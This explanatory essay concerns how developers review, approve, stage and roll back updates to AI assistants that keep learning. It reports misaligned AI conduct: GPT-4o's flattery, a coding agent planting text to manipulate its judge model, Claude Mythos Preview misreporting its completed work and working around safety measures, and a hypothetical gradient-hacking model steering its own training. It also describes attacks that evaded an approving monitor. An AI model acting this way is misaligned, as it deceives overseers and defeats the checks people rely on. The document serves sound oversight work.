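- On Monday 28 April, it began a full return to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

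According to OpenAI, the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, which was annoying and also raised concerns about mental health.

OpenAI reviewed its sycophantic update before release and approved it. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the expert testers. The A/B tests were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because their measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used. If users reward flattery during training, they will reward it in the test too. The testers' impressions came from a different source, so they deserved more weight than one result among several.

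Still, giving every tester a veto would block many good batches. Suppose the invented developer has five testers, and each wrongly objects to one good batch in twenty. At least one of them would object to 23% of good batches, or about twelve a year. If someone instead has to write a test for the suspected problem after each objection, that takes a day or two of the week's spare time. OpenAI could have given both versions a hundred questions in which the user was plainly wrong, and compared how often each agreed. A change that became obvious within two days of release would probably have shown up.

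OpenAI now commits to explicitly approving a model's behaviour at each launch. Problems with deception, invented facts, reliability or personality can block a release even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before release. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and planned to change training to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

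OpenAI didn't announce its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it expected the changes to be subtle. Afterwards it concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch. A developer with weekly releases would find that conclusion hard to apply, because it rules out a lighter review for batches that look minor.

### Staff, users, an older model or an outsider

A developer's staff are the obvious approvers because they can see the training logs, the weights and the model's internal activity. But their employer gains from releasing, and in April 2025 OpenAI staff gave favourable numbers more weight than their colleagues' doubts. A developer can reduce the pressure to approve by keeping reviewers separate from the team that built the batch and requiring any decision to overrule the reviewers to be in writing. It can't remove the pressure, because both groups have the same employer.

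Users have no such interest in the release, and they noticed within days what OpenAI's tests had missed. But each user sees only a few conversations and may like a harmful answer, as someone who wanted malware from CodeBot would. It is therefore more useful to have volunteers describe what seems different about a candidate than to have them vote on it, because their descriptions give reviewers something to investigate, while an average rating can hide the problem.

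*Consent-Based RL*, an online post about reinforcement learning (training on rewards), proposes having an older version of the model do part of the reviewing. In the post's example, an agent is learning to make deliveries quickly. During practice it cuts across the kerb, runs over pedestrians and arrives sooner, and ordinary training then makes it more likely to do so again. Under the proposal, the developer first freezes a checkpoint it trusts. The frozen model reads each attempt before the training algorithm uses it, and the developer trains only on the attempts the frozen model approves.

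The judge can't drift because it never changes. The developer also saves later checkpoints and has them judge the same attempts. If the original judge approves an attempt that a later checkpoint rejects, a person examines the attempt, and the developer investigates what happened in training around the point where the verdicts diverged.

Reading only the conversations where two versions disagree directs people's time to the cases most likely to matter, but the amount of reading depends on how often the versions disagree. If they disagreed on one in 10,000 of the invented assistant's seven million weekly conversations, people would have 700 to read. At five minutes each, that would take about 58 hours, or full-time work for two or three people over a three-day review. If they disagreed on one in 1,000, the same review would take about 24 people.

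The learning copy may come to understand things that the frozen judge doesn't. In the post's example, the judge sees a delivery vehicle hit a box, while the learning copy knows that there is a person inside. The judge approves, and training reinforces the act. Using a later checkpoint as the judge would help only if the developer had saved one after the model learned that boxes can contain people but before it learned not to mind hitting them. The post offers two replies, both of them predictions rather than experimental results. A well-meaning model that picks up a bad habit in training may still think the habit is wrong, as many smokers do, so later checkpoints would still object. Alternatively, the developer could train the frozen model to predict what happens in the task, so that it learns the same facts without being rewarded for exploiting them.

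Commenters on the post also objected that a model rewarded for passing the judge will learn to look good to the judge. Anthropic has already seen a coding agent, in early internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, add text intended to manipulate a language-model judge that had repeatedly rejected its work. Anthropic counted fewer than ten such cases and thought the text was unlikely to fool most models.

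A developer can make it harder for an AI system to persuade its judge by restricting what the judge reads. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model approves or blocks the agent's commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. The model was worse at judging overeager actions when Anthropic also included the agent's messages and the results of its commands. A frozen judge of coding work could operate the same way. The approach doesn't help when the judge has to evaluate the answer itself, such as whether advice is honest.

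One commenter also pointed out that a "gradient hacker", a model that tries to steer its own training, would want control over training. If the frozen version already had bad goals, it could approve data that preserved them, and later versions might share those goals and never disagree. It is safer to let the judge reject data than to let it release a batch. Judging also takes more compute for a continual learner than the post suggests. The post treats judging as a one-time job because the developer can reuse approved data, but the invented assistant's judge would have seven million new conversations to review every week.

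An outside evaluator can hold back tests from the developer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, did this for Claude Code's auto mode in a two-week pilot described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that got past the approving model. After Anthropic strengthened the model, Apollo tested it on a separate set. The stronger version caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic couldn't have tuned the model to the second set, so the improvement was probably real.

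Outside evaluators are slower, usually have less access to the model, and often depend on the developer for payment. A two-week evaluation like Apollo's would span two of the invented developer's releases. The evaluator could instead examine each new reference version in depth once a quarter and run a private set of questions on every weekly candidate. It would have to replace those questions regularly.

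### Reviewers under load

Staff reviewers can also stop paying attention. The best recent evidence on this comes from software companies, where AI tools have greatly increased the amount of code that people must approve. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.

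The company reached the target in ten months. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

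The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed about the same, so quality did not fall suddenly, though He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and outages. Part of the decline in human review was deliberate, since the company wanted the increase, bought unlimited AI tools and later began approving some changes automatically.

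Other software projects face some of the same pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research projects. Throughout the period, someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. For the people who relied most heavily on fleets of AI agents, the rate fell from about 50% at the start of 2024 to below 30%. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers and found that 82% had used AI to review code. Interviews suggested that the rising volume was one reason.

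Approving a single command takes less effort than reviewing code, and people seem to do it with less care. Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's figures, users accepted 93% of these requests as of March 2026 and 97% by August. Most of the commands were probably safe, so those rates don't prove carelessness.

Anthropic then tested this more directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, didn't tell them what it was measuring, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's approving model blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer.

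These figures probably make batch review look worse than it is. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own at risk, and permission requests interrupt people who are trying to do something else. Batch reviewers decide once a week, and reviewing is their job. Claude Code users also judged more carefully when they were shown a whole plan to approve, rejecting 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests.

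Parts of a batch review are just as repetitive, though. Reviewers may read hundreds of transcripts with almost nothing wrong in them, and their attention may fade as the testers' did in long sessions. Approving the weekly batch can also become a habit, because if 51 of the year's 52 batches are sound, a reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time. The pattern that He and colleagues found could also recur if a developer adds products or releases without adding reviewers. Every batch would still be signed in these cases, so the developer also needs to record how many transcripts the reviewers read and what they wrote about them.

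Anthropic's method also works as a regular check on reviewers' attention. The hypothetical developer could put 20 transcripts with known faults into each week's reading. If the reviewers catch 18 a week in spring but only 9 by autumn, the developer has to change their workload before it trusts another approval.

Auto mode's 89% is weak evidence that a model could handle approval alone. That model was checking single commands against written rules, which is much easier than detecting that another model has become less honest. In Anthropic's March tests, it also let through 17% of 52 real actions where an agent went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic advised against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

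### Review before staff use a new version

Employees often use a new version before customers do. In a company whose system learns every night, engineers might even work with the learning copy, which could then access the company's source code, its training data and the questions in the approval test.

Anthropic used to allow internal use of a model version as soon as it had done well enough on tests run during training. For Claude Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour review first, which it described in the model's April 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model). During the review, only a small testing group could use the model while specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen assessments at once. Automated agents audited the model, and the specialists checked whether it would steal its own weights and replayed a week of real requests from the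 company's coding agents. Research leaders reviewed the combined recommendation before allowing wider internal use.

The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. They noticed that the model sometimes misrepresented its work, for example by claiming to have completed steps it had not. But they missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only when staff used the model under monitoring. Anthropic explains that automated auditors cannot easily simulate very long tasks, that a small group of testers covers few situations, and that a one-day limit focuses attention on the most blatant faults. The worst behaviours were also rare. If a model tries to get round a restriction once in 10,000 responses, testers need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

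Anthropic called the review a coarse but worthwhile check and said it would repeat it for future models. In its later system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its monitoring of internal use still caught rare cases of the model working around safety measures.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar experience with a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole tasks, and then replayed some of the situations that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more bad actions and missed only ones the company judged to be low severity, so OpenAI restored limited access.

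In August 2026, OpenAI began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered some. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) quotes vice president Amelia Glaese as saying that the requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see." The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only where the risk is that a model evades oversight. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic welcomed an earlier policy's attention to misalignment in internal use but considered the policy a weak commitment because it did not specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI is revising that policy again.

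Both companies designed these reviews for new frontier models, but a system that learns continually produces new versions much faster. In the invented example, a 24-hour review of every nightly candidate would occupy one team every day and leave it no time to investigate what it found. The developer could instead keep staff on the released version and screen only the weekly batch, for one day. If the batch passes, some employees could use it under monitoring for the other two days of the review, so that the people deciding whether to approve it also see how it behaves in real work.

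## Approving a range of changes in advance

Approving each batch separately takes the invented assistant's reviewers three days a week for as long as the assistant keeps learning. The alternative is to decide once, in advance, which kinds of change are acceptable, which tests each must pass, and which results require a full review. Any change within the approved range can then go live without a new decision. Medical device regulators have the most experience with this approach.

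### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, so makers often have to apply again when they want to change it. This system is poorly suited to software that improves with new data. To address this, the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The agency set out the details in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and reissued the document in August 2025 with the same three-part plan.

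The maker submits the plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later make the planned changes without applying again. The parts are:

1. The Description of Modifications lists each change the maker intends to make. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test.
2. The Modification Protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the passing scores in advance.
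3. The Impact Assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

The testing rules partly overlap with a weekly batch review. The maker compares each modified version with the original device and the previous modified version. If a change fails its test and the maker can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the change.

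The maker also has to state in the plan whether updates will be automatic or involve a person, and whether every device gets the same update or each hospital's copy adapts to its own patients. The FDA regards automatic updates as more complex and suggests that makers limit how far they can go. It also asks how often updates will happen, which could range from once a year to continuously.

### What falls outside a plan

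A change falls outside the plan if the plan doesn't list it or if the maker doesn't follow the plan's protocol. If the change is significant, the maker will probably need a new application. Selling the device with such a change can break federal law, and the FDA can respond by seizing devices or seeking a court order. Planned changes must also keep the device within its intended use. Changing the plan itself generally takes a new application too.

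The FDA gives a hypothetical example of software that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable. The software's change plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the share of real emergencies it detects stays within a set margin of the original device's.

In one scenario, retraining reduces false alarms, detection stays within the margin, and the maker releases the update. In another, false alarms and detection don't change, but the maker notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The plan has no method for testing predictions, so the maker needs a new application before it can advertise this ability.

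The second scenario is close to what could happen to a system that keeps learning, because nobody set out to teach the model to predict anything and the planned tests didn't reveal that it could. The example assumes that the maker notices the ability, but a maker who checked only false alarms and detection would have seen no change in either score.

### Fibresolve

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from CT scans. The FDA authorised it in 2024 along with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes version 2, which the maker, IMVARIA, developed under that plan.

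Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combines the two models' results. If any of the extra information is missing, the software uses version 1.

The plan required version 2 to meet the original targets of identifying more than 30% of patients with the disease and clearing more than 80% of those without it. The maker also had to show that neither score was more than 10 percentage points below version 1's. Both versions assessed the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

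| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily. The versions disagreed on ten patients and, judging by the scores, version 2 was right about eight of them. Eight out of ten is not enough to prove an improvement, but the plan only required evidence that the update wasn't much worse. The 10-point margin was generous, since a fall from 41% to 31% would mean missing about a quarter of the patients that version 1 found.

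The maker ran this test itself, on the same patients it had used to win authorisation. That makes the comparison between versions precise, but makers who reuse test data can learn enough about it to bias later results, a risk the FDA asks them to address. One reuse probably does little harm, but the hypothetical assistant's developer would reuse its test questions 52 times a year.

Few makers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found them for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. The researchers thought the process was generally accessible to makers with differing levels of experience, and could not say why others had not used it. Regulators elsewhere are interested, though. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, an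 international forum of device regulators has published principles for agencies that want to adopt similar plans.

### The EU's rule for systems that learn after sale

The European Union's AI Act applies a similar idea to high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and software for choosing job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

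Under Article 43(4), if a high-risk system keeps learning after sale, changes to the system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification as long as the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. Under Article 15, the provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into what the system learns next.

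The more detailed the list of changes must be, the less learning this rule permits. If "performance will improve with use" were enough, almost any learning would qualify. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, point out that the supporting guidance and technical standards are still evolving. The level of detail matters even more because providers assess many high-risk systems themselves, including those for recruitment, so it's possible that nobody outside the company will read the list before sale. The FDA, by contrast, reviews every plan.

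A provider's list also can't cover changes another company makes. Khan and Saeed note that many medical systems are built on a general-purpose model whose developer can retrain it, which could change how those systems behave without their providers doing anything.

The EU has postponed these rules. They were due to apply from August 2026 to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to Khan and Saeed, it also lets the European Commission relax some requirements for regulated products where other laws already give equivalent protection.

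### When a frontier model counts as modified

A coding assistant is not normally a high-risk system under the AI Act, so its developer would look to the rules for the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models. These rules mostly define when a change is large enough to require new paperwork or a new risk assessment, and they don't approve a range of changes in advance.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must update their report on a model when they have reason to think their case for accepting its risks no longer holds, for instance because further training has materially changed its abilities. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the changed model. Signatories must generally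 update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law leaves large developers to explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed that much. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

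All these triggers assume that someone can identify the change that matters. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a model that learns continually has no natural boundary between versions, and asks whether it becomes a new version after a million conversations or after ten million. Weekly releases create a boundary, but each batch of changes may be too small to count as substantial, so the developer should compare each release with the last version it reported on.

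Computing power is also a poor trigger. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning for fewer than 100 steps can badly weaken a model's refusals while using a tiny fraction of that amount. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) makes a related point about laws that select models by the computing power used to train them, which becomes a less reliable guide to a model's abilities if the model can gain new ones in use.

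Another approach is to limit the rate of change between whole models. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

### Listing what a general-purpose model may learn

Fibresolve reports whether a scan indicates the disease. An update can introduce only two kinds of error, and the maker can measure both on 300 patients. A coding assistant can make many more kinds of error, and training it on one task can change how it behaves on others, as when models trained to write insecure code began giving harmful advice about everyday life.

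Developers can easily list the methods by which an assistant will learn, but listing the results is much harder. "Weekly training on whether users keep the suggested edits" is a precise description of a method, but the model might learn to write better Python, give shorter answers or be more willing to write malware. The FDA recommends seeking advance approval for a few specific changes, each with its own test, which rules out most of what makes continual learning attractive.

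Part of the invented assistant's learning could still fit into a plan:

| Change (invented example) | In the plan? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting add-on weights to one customer's coding conventions | Yes, if the tests pass | Narrow purpose, and easy to remove |
| Weekly training of the main weights on whether users keep edits | Only if the tests can stand in for a list of results | The method is known but the results are not |
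| A new reward signal | No | It changes what all later training aims for |
| Access to a new tool | No | The assistant could take actions that nobody has tested |
| A marked gain in finding security flaws | No, whatever caused it | A new ability with harmful uses |

Wilf-Townsend asks whether it will be possible to permit some kinds of learned change and forbid others, and suggests that regulators may want to control how developers let their models change. The table applies this kind of control to the methods. The second row is the hardest, and it covers most of what the assistant learns.

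### Fixing the test results instead

One reply is that reviewers don't need to know what a model will learn if they can set the results it must still achieve. The FDA's plans already partly work this way. In the intensive care example, the plan sets limits on false alarms and missed emergencies, and any retraining that stays within them is acceptable. The plan doesn't list the patterns the model will learn from new data. The FDA also says that more comprehensive testing could support a broader set of changes.

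For the invented assistant, a plan might allow any week's learning to go live if none of ten traits, such as honesty and refusal of harmful requests, scores more than 2 points below its level in the reference version. As with Fibresolve, the developer would have to show that a larger fall is unlikely, so an inconclusive result would count against the update.

That standard takes a lot of test questions. Suppose the developer uses 30 questions per trait, enough for a minimum detectable drift of 3.2 points. The standard error is 3.2 divided by 2.8, or about 1.14 points. Ruling out a fall of more than 2 points at the usual 5% level requires a measured change above −2 + 1.645 × 1.14, or about −0.1. An unchanged candidate would pass this test only 54% of the time on each trait, and would almost never pass on all ten. For it to pass all ten in 90% of weeks, it must pass each 99% of the time, which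 takes about 155 questions per trait.

Approving a range of changes in advance is feasible, and it saves the most work where separate reviews are impractical. With 500 customer copies that learn separately, reviewing every copy in full would take 1,500 review days a week. Under the plan, about 50 unchanged copies would fail the tests by chance each week, and each would keep its current version. If people investigated only copies that failed two weeks in a row, with new questions each week, about five unchanged copies would need investigation each week, taking 15 review days. Copies that had drifted would add to that. The tests would need a lot of computing, though, because with six paraphrases and two answers per question, the 500 copies would have to write 9.3 million test replies a week.

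The reply is weaker for behaviour that nobody thought to test. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update would probably have met the criteria in a plan written the month before, because none of the tests measured flattery. OpenAI overruled the expert testers who had doubts, but under a plan that released every passing batch automatically, nobody would have consulted them.

Tests for decline also miss worrying improvements. An assistant that became much better at breaking into computers could pass the tests for all ten traits, as the intensive care software kept its scores while learning to predict. The plan therefore needs upper limits on dangerous abilities as well as minimum standards for good conduct.

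Fixed tests are also easier to game. Even if the developer keeps the test questions out of the training data, it will still choose training settings that pass the tests. It would do better to set the passing scores and the sampling method in advance, and draw new questions for each batch.

The FDA has not settled how to handle such open-ended systems either. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking for views on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

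Results on tests fixed in advance are enough evidence to approve changes with narrow effects, such as one customer's add-on weights, because the developer can test most of what could go wrong and remove the weights if it misses something. They aren't enough for the main weights, which affect everything the assistant does. Stronger evidence, such as a guarantee covering a whole region of weights, might change this, but nobody can yet give one for a large language model. Until then, a plan can speed up the weekly review of the main weights by setting the tests and passing scores beforehand, while people still read the changed answers and decide whether to approve the update.

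A plan also goes out of date as the model and its users change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes re-evaluating a model automatically whenever it drifts too far from the version evaluators tested. The hypothetical developer could also have the plan and the reference version expire each quarter, so that reviewers have to approve the list of changes again.

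## Releasing in stages and restoring an earlier version

An approved batch can still fail in ordinary use. In a staged release, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users first and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. Engineers often call this first stage a canary release. If something does go wrong, the developer returns users to an earlier version, which requires a saved copy that still works.

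### How long a small trial takes

Suppose the invented assistant's new version fails badly once in 10,000 conversations. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n conversations is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which is 63% after 10,000 conversations and reaches 95% after about 30,000. Dividing three by the failure rate gives the approximate number of conversations needed for a 95% chance. The assistant has 1,000,000 conversations a day, so a trial on 1% of them takes three days to reach 30,000.

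A larger trial is faster, but it exposes more people while staff work out what they are seeing:

| Share of conversations (invented example) | Time to reach 30,000 | Further conversations if staff take a day to recognise the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 days | 10,000 |
| 5% | 14 hours | 50,000 |
| 10% | 7 hours | 100,000 |
| 100% | 43 minutes | 1,000,000 |

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends releasing a prompt change to 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. For the invented assistant, that would be 50,000 to 200,000 conversations, enough to reveal much rarer faults than the 1% trial would. A small share suits faults that take time to notice, such as a security hole that a customer finds days later.

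The calculation assumes that someone recognises each failure. If users or monitors recognise only one in ten, the trial needs 300,000 conversations, or thirty days at 1%. In the small trial of the flattering GPT-4o update, people liked the flattery, so a longer trial with the same measurements would not have helped.

A fault is also hard to recognise when the complaints about it look like ordinary ones. The three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 stayed live for 34, 15 and 4 days, and Anthropic found the early complaints hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback. For any change that might make the product less capable, it has since promised a gradual rollout and a "soak period", in which the change runs for a set time before it is released more widely.

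Trials are even worse at detecting an increase in an existing failure. If the serving version fails once in 10,000 conversations and the candidate fails twice as often, a three-day trial on 1% of traffic would produce about six failures instead of three, a difference that could easily be chance. An 80% chance of detecting the increase requires roughly 100,000 conversations, or ten days, and by then the next batch is due.

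The choice of users also affects which faults a trial finds. If the invented developer put 1% of its 500 business customers in the trial, it would include only five companies. A fault that affected ten of the 500 would have about a nine in ten chance of affecting none of those five. Choosing 1% of conversations at random would include every kind of customer, but users would see the assistant's behaviour change from one conversation to the next.

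One workable schedule for the hypothetical assistant is to release each batch to 1% of users for three days, then to 10% for one day, and then to everyone. This four-day trial and the three-day review fill the week, and the trial raises the average wait before a learned change reaches all users from 6 days to 10. If a batch fails late in the trial, there is no time to repair it, so users keep the old version and the repair goes into the next batch.

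### Writing the stop conditions first

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends setting the stop conditions before a trial begins and naming someone with the authority to stop it. This is because people who have just spent a week on a release are badly placed to decide, during the trial, whether problems are serious enough to stop it.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) requires Australian government agencies to release AI systems in phases, either by splitting traffic between the old and new versions or by starting with some of the users. Agencies should also have a rollout and rollback strategy, check that a new version is stable before sending it traffic, and be able to return to the last stable version. Under the standard, critical failures that the agency has defined in advance trigger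 an automatic rollback, and a person analyses any other failure and decides what to do.

The hypothetical developer could have one confirmed case of the assistant writing malware trigger an automatic stop. A rise in complaints or an unusual pattern of commands would alert the person on duty. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* suggests automatic triggers for leaks of private data and abnormal use of tools. Software can count both without judging the quality of an answer.

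Staff will want to check the results every day, but repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If they run an ordinary test at the 5% level at the end of each of three days and stop the release at any alarm, they will stop a harmless candidate about 11% of the time. They can instead use statistical methods designed for repeated checks, or fixed limits such as a maximum number of confirmed failures.

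A staged release of an agent can limit more than the share of users. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* also proposes limits on the candidate's tools, number of calls, data access and running time. A candidate that can change records or start other processes may need a shadow mode instead, in which it works on real requests but its actions take no effect. However, an agent's later steps depend on the results of its earlier ones, so a shadow trial of a long task soon stops resembling the real task.

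A trial can also lower a system's overall performance. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a system that put every retrained model through a two-stage trial before full release. They ran it on 13 data streams and scored it by its correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When the penalty for retraining was no larger than the loss from one wrong prediction, removing the trial, and with it the ability to roll back, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. This is a fair warning for products whose mistakes do little harm, but the score counted every wrong prediction equally, so the result doesn't apply well to a fault such as help with malware.

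### What a restorable checkpoint contains

A file of weights is not enough to restore a system that keeps learning. The invented developer needs to save these parts together, because each depends on the others:

| Part | Why the developer needs it |
|---|---|
| Main weights | They determine most of what the assistant does |
| Add-on weights | They can misbehave with any main weights other than the ones used in their training |
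| Optimiser state | The training algorithm keeps running averages of recent gradients, and without them the learning copy's first updates after a restore can be erratic |
| Prompts and settings | Developers adjust them to a particular version of the model |
| Reward settings | They decide what the learning copy learns next |
| Memory store | An older model may read notes that a later one wrote |
| Record of training data | It identifies the conversations behind each version, and the version that produced them |

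Prompts are the easiest part of a rollback to overlook. Anthropic began adjusting Claude Code to Opus 4.7 weeks before releasing that model, because each model behaves differently. Restoring old weights under a new prompt would create a combination that nobody has tested. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* adds two items to what a rollback should cover: the versions of tools and connected software, and any steps needed to convert stored records back to an older format.

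The optimiser state takes up most of the space. If the hypothetical assistant has 500 billion weights at two bytes each, the weights fill one terabyte. A common kind of optimiser also keeps two averages for every weight, and at four bytes each these fill another four terabytes. Saving all five terabytes every night would take up 1,825 terabytes after a year. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storage would then cost $36,500 a month.

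The developer can keep far less and still have good choices:

- Complete nightly checkpoints for five weeks take 175 terabytes.
- The weights of each weekly release for a year take 52 terabytes.
- A complete copy of each quarterly reference version takes 20 terabytes a year.

The total is 247 terabytes, which costs about $5,000 a month to store. The memory store and training records would add to this, but data protection law usually limits keeping the training records more than cost does.

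How long to keep copies depends on how long faults take to find. The invented assistant's tests take about four weeks to reveal a loss of 1 point a week on a trait whose scores vary little, and eight weeks on one whose scores vary a lot. The nightly copies go back far enough for the first case, but only the weekly copies do for the second. Real faults can take longer to find. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a habit OpenAI's models had of mentioning goblins and other creatures. The company first saw the habit clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. It retired the personality setting behind the habit only in March 2026, and it says the habit may have started before anyone noticed it.

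If drift began before the oldest checkpoint, every available copy has it, and rolling back cannot remove it. Replacing the reference version can hide this drift, because a developer who does so each quarter may approve a slightly worse version each time. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* proposes a bridge test, which compares the new reference with the old one and allows the replacement only if the loss on each protected trait stays within a tolerance. The greatest total loss on a trait is the current allowance for a candidate plus every tolerance used so far. With 2 points for each and four replacements in a year, the total is 2 + 4 × 2 = 10 points. This sum holds only if the tests stay the same throughout. The possible buildup of losses is a good reason to keep the first reference version indefinitely, which costs only $100 a month.

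Old copies also stop working as the software around them changes. The developer should restore one in a test environment every few months, run the fixed questions on it and compare the answers with those from its original review. Otherwise the developer's first attempt to restore a copy may come during an emergency.

### Rolling back, step by step

Restoring the serving copy doesn't repair the learning copy, which produced the faulty batch and has probably gone on learning since. For the invented assistant, a complete rollback has six steps:

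1. **Detect and confirm.** Staff reproduce the fault on the new version and check that the previous release doesn't have it. For a fault on the automatic list, software skips this step and switches back at once.
2. **Stop the learning.** Nightly training and all releases halt. The Australian standard's checks before deployment include understanding how to turn off learning in live use.
3. **Apply an interim fix.** A change to the system prompt can take effect in minutes, as OpenAI's did on the Sunday night before it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. If the fault is severe, the developer can switch off the feature.
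4. **Move the traffic.** Servers load the restored version and take over conversations in stages, so that none is overwhelmed. For GPT-4o this took about a day.
5. **Restore the learning copy and quarantine the data.** The learning copy returns to a checkpoint without the fault, and conversations with the bad version stay out of its training data.
6. **Find the cause before learning resumes.** If the cause was a reward setting, restoring the weights and training on the same reward will bring the fault back.

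Step 4 is awkward for agents that run long tasks. The Australian standard suggests letting these tasks finish on the old servers during an update, so that they aren't interrupted. This is sensible for a routine release, but in a rollback the old servers are running the faulty version. Letting a six-hour task finish could mean up to six more hours of damage.

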